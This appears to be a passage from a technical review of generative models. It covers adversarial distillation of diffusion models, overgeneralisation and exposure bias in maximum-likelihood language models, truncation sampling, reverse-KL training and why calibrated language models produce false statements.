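Adversarial training is now used mostly to make diffusion models faster. In distillation, a student model learns to produce in one or a few steps what its teacher produces in dozens. A student that goes from noise to image in one step can't choose gradually between possible images, so training it with squared error is more likely to blur its output. Training against a discriminator favours a single sharp image instead.

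Many distillation methods combine an adversarial loss with others, but *ROAD* (2026) uses an adversarial loss alone, in a single training stage. Its one-step version of SDXL reached an FID of 11.03, better than every method it was compared with. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) first distils a diffusion model for 40,000 steps, then refines the student against a discriminator for up to 20,000 more. The student needs no guidance to generate images. The reported score comes from the checkpoint with the lowest FID.

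Other distillation methods minimise the reverse KL between the student and the teacher, which brings back the problem of missing modes. *CoDMD* (2026) analyses a simple case where the teacher has several separate modes and the student can fit only one. If the student reproduces a mode with share π of the teacher's output, the divergence is −log π. With modes of 60% and 40%, that is 0.51 nats for the larger and 0.92 for the smaller, so minimising the divergence leads the student to reproduce the larger mode, with no further penalty for omitting the other.

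One-step generation doesn't require a teacher. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) trains a generator from scratch and reports an FID of 1.29 on 256 × 256 ImageNet images. Some recent methods train directly on a Fréchet distance, which makes FID a poor test of their results. *AdvFD* (2026), which adds an adversarial term to such a loss, therefore also measures the distance in feature spaces that training did not use.

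Stand-alone adversarial networks have also improved. R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has FIDs of 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet64, according to Zheng and colleagues. Without guidance, the original EDM scores 1.79 on CIFAR-10 and EDM2-S scores 1.58 on ImageNet64, but they need 35 and 63 network evaluations per image, while R3GAN needs one.

### Before and after correction

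Today's image models still overgeneralise without guidance or truncation, though the best do so much less than older ones. Karras and colleagues observed this directly where the true distribution was known. For photographs, the evidence is indirect but consistent, since pushing samples away from a weaker model's errors, discarding improbable tokens, and fine-tuning against the model's own samples all improve FID.

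Adversarial networks do not necessarily produce more plausible images. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, 2026) measured precision and recall on CIFAR-10 with the nearest-neighbour method.

| Model | Type | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | Adversarial | 0.674 | 0.467 | 1.86 |
| EDM | Diffusion | 0.675 | 0.618 | 1.96 |
| Consistency model | One-step, distilled | 0.688 | 0.560 | 3.57 |
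| RS-IMLE with a new mapping network | Nearest-sample | 0.896 | 0.773 | 3.97 |

The diffusion model matches StyleGAN-XL, the adversarial model, in precision and produces more of the data's variety. StyleGAN-XL should have had higher precision if adversarial training still had the advantage that many researchers saw in 2015. The last model scores highest on both measures. It descends from Li and Malik's nearest-sample method, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood under certain conditions. Its scores should be read with caution because its FID is worse and the test may favour it. Its training pulls samples towards individual training images, and the test used those same images as its reference.

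Guidance changes the typical fault. Classifier-free guidance moves samples into a narrower region than the data occupy, so guided models are more likely to lose unusual images than to spread into gaps in the data. Autoguidance appears to reduce variety less, but the evidence for this is its FID and a selection of pictures. Text-to-image systems almost always use guidance, yet they still draw people with extra fingers. This can happen when the strong and weak models assign the extra finger the same probability, because their predictions then agree and guidance makes no correction.

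## Do language models trained by maximum likelihood overgeneralise?

Language models provide a cleaner test of maximum likelihood than image models. An autoregressive model computes the exact probability of any passage, so its training needs no lower bound or Markov chain. It also draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't need the Gaussian pixel noise that blurs images. If such a model still writes nonsense, the cause can't be an intractable likelihood or simple output noise.

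### Small errors over long passages

A model that picks an impossible token once in 1,000 draws and otherwise matches the data has a forward KL of −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats, per token. That is hardly noticeable next to GPT-2 Large's loss on human text, which is about 2.5 nats per token. But the probability that a 1,000-token passage contains no impossible tokens is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so 63% of passages contain at least one. The forward KL over the whole passage is 1 nat, which equals −ln(1 − s), where s = 0.63 is the fraction of passages containing an impossible token.

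Errors compound in this way even if the model is just as accurate after a mistake as before it. Exposure bias is a separate problem. Training shows the model only real text as context, so its predictions may get worse once its own output contains a mistake. If one impossible token raised the error rate to 5% for the rest of the passage, the expected number of impossible tokens would rise from 1 to about 19. The likelihood the model assigns to human text would stay the same, because human text never contains those contexts.

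In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) observed such a drift in a recurrent network that generated speech sounds. After 500 generation steps, its internal states lay in a different region from those that real recordings produced.

### More varied than human text

The comparison that showed Real NVP's distribution to be more spread out than that of face photographs also works for text. If −log Q is higher on average over a model's own passages (this average is the model's entropy) than over human text, the model's distribution is more spread out than that of human writing.

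*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared human text with GPT-2's own text using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on long passages it had generated. In its own passages, it was as if the model were choosing among about 61 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 24.

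The difference persists in larger models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested four families of base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models had up to 72 billion parameters and continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. As the passage went on, the loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy per token in generated text kept rising.

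For prose, the gap shrank roughly as the −0.05 power of model size, so a model ten times larger had a gap only 11% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size halved the gap. Newer model families did somewhat better on prose, with an exponent of around −0.13, so a tenfold increase shrank the gap by 26%.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference between prose and code with a simple model of rare words. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, then the chance of drawing a token that appeared only once among m training tokens falls as

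m^(1/α − 1)

They assume that such a token derails the rest of the passage. For their code dataset, α is about 1.5, so the chance falls as m^(−1/3). For prose, α is close to 1, and the chance hardly falls because a larger collection keeps adding new rare words. The predictions roughly match the measurements, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

Both groups link high entropy to incoherent text, and the error is in the direction Huszár predicted for maximum likelihood, although extra entropy doesn't measure what share of the passages are nonsense.

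### Why scheduled sampling learns the wrong distribution

Scheduled sampling, the remedy for exposure bias that Huszár criticised, keeps each real token in a training passage with probability ε and otherwise replaces it with one drawn from the model. The model must still predict the next real token. ε falls from 1 to 0 during training.

Huszár wrote out the objective for a sequence of two tokens, x₁ and x₂. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

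KL(P(x₁)||Q(x₁)) + ε × average over z from P(x₁) of KL(P(x₂|z)||Q(x₂|z)) + (1 − ε) × average over z from Q(x₁) of KL(P(x₂)||Q(x₂|z))

where z is the first token that the model sees. The first two terms are zero when Q = P. The third contains P(x₂) instead of P(x₂|z), because the real second token followed a first token that the program has hidden. If the model has the right frequencies for the first token, its best prediction for the second is

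Q(x₂|z) = εP(x₂|z) + (1 − ε)P(x₂)

This equals P(x₂|z) only if ε = 1 or the two tokens are independent. In the earlier example of "New York" and "Los Angeles", ε was 0 and half of the phrases came out wrong. At ε = ½, a quarter would still be wrong. Huszár concludes that the method pushes a model towards memorising which tokens are common at each position and ignoring what came before.

Scheduled sampling had nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest. Huszár suspected that training had stopped before the model reached the faulty optimum. Lamb and colleagues accepted the proof but took the method's practical gains as evidence of a weakness in ordinary training.

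"Professor Forcing" added a discriminator that compares the network's internal states on real text with its states during generation. These states are continuous, so gradients can pass through them. The method brought the two sets of states closer together, and human evaluators preferred its samples. On text, the benefit was small: the loss fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character in a character-level model and did not change in a word-level one. But these losses measure predictions made from real preceding text, so they are a poor test of whether the method reduced exposure bias.

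### Adversarial training with discrete tokens

In adversarial training, the generator always learns from its own output, so the method seemed a natural way to fix exposure bias. However, because tokens are discrete, the discriminator's gradient cannot pass back through them to the generator.

SeqGAN, a text network from 2017, therefore used a method from reinforcement learning. It treats the discriminator's score R(x) as a reward and follows the average of

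R(x) × ∇log Q(x)

over generated passages x. One number then has to indicate how good a whole passage is, without showing which token was at fault. To assign credit to individual tokens, SeqGAN completes each unfinished sentence several times and averages the scores. The gradient estimates are noisy even so.

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, compared text GANs with a model trained by maximum likelihood. They built their own GAN from the most useful published improvements and tried 300 settings for it on each dataset, compared with 50 for the likelihood model. In one experiment the data came from another network, so they could compute log P exactly. The table shows the average −log P of each model's samples; lower means more plausible.

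| Model | Average of −log P |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At temperature 1, the likelihood model produces the least plausible samples, as expected if it overgeneralises. Lowering the temperature makes its samples more plausible than those of every GAN in the table. But the plausibility score ignores variety, and at temperature 0.001 the model repeats a single sequence.

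Caccia and colleagues therefore varied the temperature of all the models and compared them on quality and diversity together. At every level of diversity, maximum likelihood gave better samples than the GANs trained by reinforcement learning, both on the artificial data and on news sentences. For example, at a temperature of 0.8, the maximum-likelihood model's news sentences shared more short phrases with real news than LeakGAN's did (a score of 0.32 against 0.27), and fewer with one another (0.41 against 0.51). Phrase overlap is a crude measure of quality, since sentences that scored well on it could still make little sense, but measures based on separate language models gave the same ranking.

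*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also found that maximum likelihood did best when quality and diversity were measured together. A later GAN came closer to matching maximum likelihood. Its text had slightly better overall consistency but worse consistency between neighbouring words, according to *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019).

Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias does less harm than the difficulty of training GANs on text. Their experiments show that the adversarial training they tested did more harm than the exposure bias it was meant to fix, but they don't establish how much harm exposure bias does. The comparison is also weak evidence about the choice of divergence, because noisy gradients could have spoiled the result for any objective. The generator's entropy did drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began, which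 bears on overgeneralisation because part of the apparent gain in quality may have come from narrowing the distribution. Lowering the temperature also narrows it, with less computation.

### Cutting off the tail

Holtzman and colleagues blamed the incoherence of GPT-2's raw samples on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together come up too often. Their method, nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then rescales the remaining probabilities and samples from them. The older top-k method keeps a fixed number of tokens, which is too many when only one word fits and too few when hundreds do.

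The table compares 5,000 passages from GPT-2 Large with human text. Perplexity should be close to the human value. HUSE measures how hard it is to tell generated text from human text using both human ratings and the model's probabilities, and higher is better.

| Method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Unmodified sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
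| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, 640 tokens | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |

Unmodified samples are about 0.6 nats per token less probable than human text under the same model. Nucleus sampling removes nearly all of this difference. Always choosing the most probable token makes the text more probable than human text, and it repeats in a loop.

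The HUSE scores for the truncated methods are inflated. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, which would have pushed the scores close to zero, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed 10% of the original distribution back in before measuring. The forward KL of a truncated model is infinite if human writers ever use a discarded token. If the model's probabilities were accurate and truncation removed exactly 5% of the probability at every step, only about one in 28,500 human passages of 200 tokens would contain no discarded tokens.

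Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, trace the tail to the forward KL's heavy penalty for omissions. A model that often sees each training passage only once keeps meeting new text, so it hedges by giving every token some probability. They describe the result as a mixture:

Q = λP + (1 − λ)U

where U is nearly uniform over the vocabulary. If U has a weight of 1% and there are 50,000 tokens, each impossible token has a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Yet just one 1,000-token passage in about 23,000 would contain no draw from U. A low threshold could remove these tokens without touching most of the good ones.

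Nucleus sampling does not follow this rule exactly. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so a 95% nucleus excludes every other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues instead discard a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the uncertainty at that step. People found the resulting long documents more plausible.

The mixture is an idealisation, but a weaker assumption also supports truncation. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, assume only that the model never gives a token less than e^(−δ) times its true probability. For an impossible token x, all the true probability lies on other tokens, and the model gives them at least e^(−δ) in total. Therefore

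Q(x) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)

and a threshold at this value removes every impossible token.

The guarantee is too weak to justify the thresholds people use. If the model underestimates some tokens by 10%, the guarantee requires a threshold of 0.1, which would discard most reasonable words in an open-ended sentence. It covers a typical threshold of 0.0009 only if the model never underestimates a token by more than 0.09%. The bound is loose because it allows for the case where all the excess probability falls on a single impossible token. Low thresholds work if the excess is spread thinly, as Hewitt and colleagues assume.

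Finlayson and colleagues also identify a form of misspecification that affects large models. A language model computes the scores of all v tokens from a vector of d numbers, where d is usually much smaller than v. A table of its log-probabilities, with a row for each token and a column for each context, therefore has rank at most d + 1. If the true table has a higher rank, no setting of the parameters can reproduce it. This "softmax bottleneck" forces some errors, but they may not cause most of the tail.

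La Rosa's tests at ordinary temperatures showed that truncation makes less difference for many newer models. But those tests used exam questions with short answers, whereas the rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues measured builds up over long passages.

### Minimising the reverse KL

Distillation avoids the obstacle that rules out the reverse KL for natural text, the unknown P. The target is a larger teacher model T, which can compute log T(x) for anything the small student model writes. The student can therefore minimise KL(Q||T), with the gradient

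average over the student's samples of (log Q(x) − log T(x)) × ∇log Q(x)

Training lowers the probability of passages that the student produces more often than the teacher does. The student learns from its own output, which also reduces exposure bias. As in image distillation, a student that is too small tends to omit some of the teacher's modes. The objective measures distance from the teacher rather than from human text, so if 5% of the teacher's output is nonsense, a student that matches the teacher perfectly will also produce nonsense 5% of the time.

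Reinforcement learning can also minimise a reverse KL. Developers often start from a pretrained model Q_ref and maximise

J(Q) = average of r(x) over samples from Q − β KL(Q||Q_ref)

where r(x) is a reward, such as a predicted human rating, and β sets the penalty for moving away from Q_ref. Define a target distribution by weighting the pretrained model with the reward:

T(x) = Q_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

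Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log(T(x)/Q_ref(x)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective cancels Q_ref:

J(Q) = β log Z − β KL(Q||T)

Since Z does not depend on Q, maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the target.

With β = 0.1, lowering an output's reward by 1 divides its probability relative to the others by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The method can therefore suppress implausible text if the reward scores it lower, but it can also suppress good answers. Suppose the pretrained model gives two correct answers 60% and 40% of the time. If their rewards are equal, the target keeps these shares. If the first answer's reward is only 0.2 higher, its share rises to 92%, and at β = 0.02 the second answer appears about once in 33,000 samples. This loss of variety comes from the target, so even a perfectly fitted model would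 show it.

The direction of the divergence can add to the loss. With equal rewards, dropping the second answer lowers J by only β ln(1/0.6), or about 0.05 at β = 0.1. Training noise could easily outweigh this penalty.

Cao and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the entropy of generated text and raised the loss on human text. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy instead of too much. The effect grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in every family. Instruction tuning can combine learning from example answers with reinforcement learning, so these results do not isolate the effect of the reverse KL.

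Lower temperatures also raised the loss on human text, so every practical correction tested reduced variety to some extent. Cao and colleagues proved that this trade-off can be avoided in principle. Their procedure lowers the probability of tokens likely to lead to highly uncertain continuations, rather than of all improbable tokens. Given accurate predictions of that future uncertainty, it corrects the entropy without raising the loss. However, it is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every token at every position.

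### Calibration and false statements

Fluent text can contain false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that good statistical prediction itself produces some of these errors, even when the training data contain no falsehoods. Their argument concerns facts that no rule can predict, such as a stranger's birthday.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them appear exactly once. By a standard estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the next such statement has about a 20% chance of being new. A model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability have that probability, on average, in real text. A model that only repeated its training data would not be calibrated, because those statements make up only about 80% of future ones. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability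 to statements it has not seen. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones from the false, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

The argument doesn't cover everything that models get wrong. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make up book titles, because the title of a published book usually appears many times in a large collection of text. They also see none for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules.

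Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". They turn a language model into a classifier that labels an output valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors. The test set is half real text and half errors drawn at random. With V as the set of valid outputs,

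error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. It is also the slope of the training loss when one scales up all the probabilities above the threshold and renormalises. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would improve the likelihood, so maximum likelihood drives δ towards zero in any model flexible enough to rescale its probabilities this way.

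This version also covers models that are too simple. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "out of" it cannot use the earlier words that show whether the sentence is about a man or a woman. If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible endings, each right half the time, the model gets at least half of its answers wrong. A longer context would reduce these errors, but more training examples would not.

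### Is a false birthday an implausible sample?

The calibration result resembles overgeneralisation in that the forward KL forces a model to give probability to true statements it has never seen, and in doing so the model also gives probability to false ones. Kalai and colleagues connect this result to theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises must either produce invalid outputs or miss some valid ones. This is close to the trade-off between precision and recall.

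A false birthday is nonetheless a different kind of error from "Lunch, marge". It reads like a true one, so it is untypical of the data only if the data contain no mistakes. Truncating improbable tokens may not remove it, since the model can give every date a similar, moderate probability. The error can also occur without misspecification, because even a model with unlimited capacity would lack information that is not in the training set. Minimising the reverse KL against the true distribution would rule out such statements, but computing that objective requires already knowing the facts.

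The strength of the guarantee depends on its assumptions. The simplest 2023 bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound is below zero and uninformative when 20% of the statements appear once. The 2025 bound subtracts only 2/364 for the same ratio, plus a term that shrinks with the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

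*Innovation* (2026) also points out that one version of the 2023 bound drops the assumption that all unseen statements are equally probable on average, but has an error term that grows with the size of the training set. For a large enough training set, this version is vacuous. Real facts may also be less arbitrary than the proofs require. If someone eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model that learns this habit will make fewer false statements about what they ate.

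Both papers also argue that false statements are not inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is poorly calibrated. Further training can move a language model in that direction. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining false answers partly on how developers test their models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and a correct one earns 1, so answering raises a model's score on average only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.
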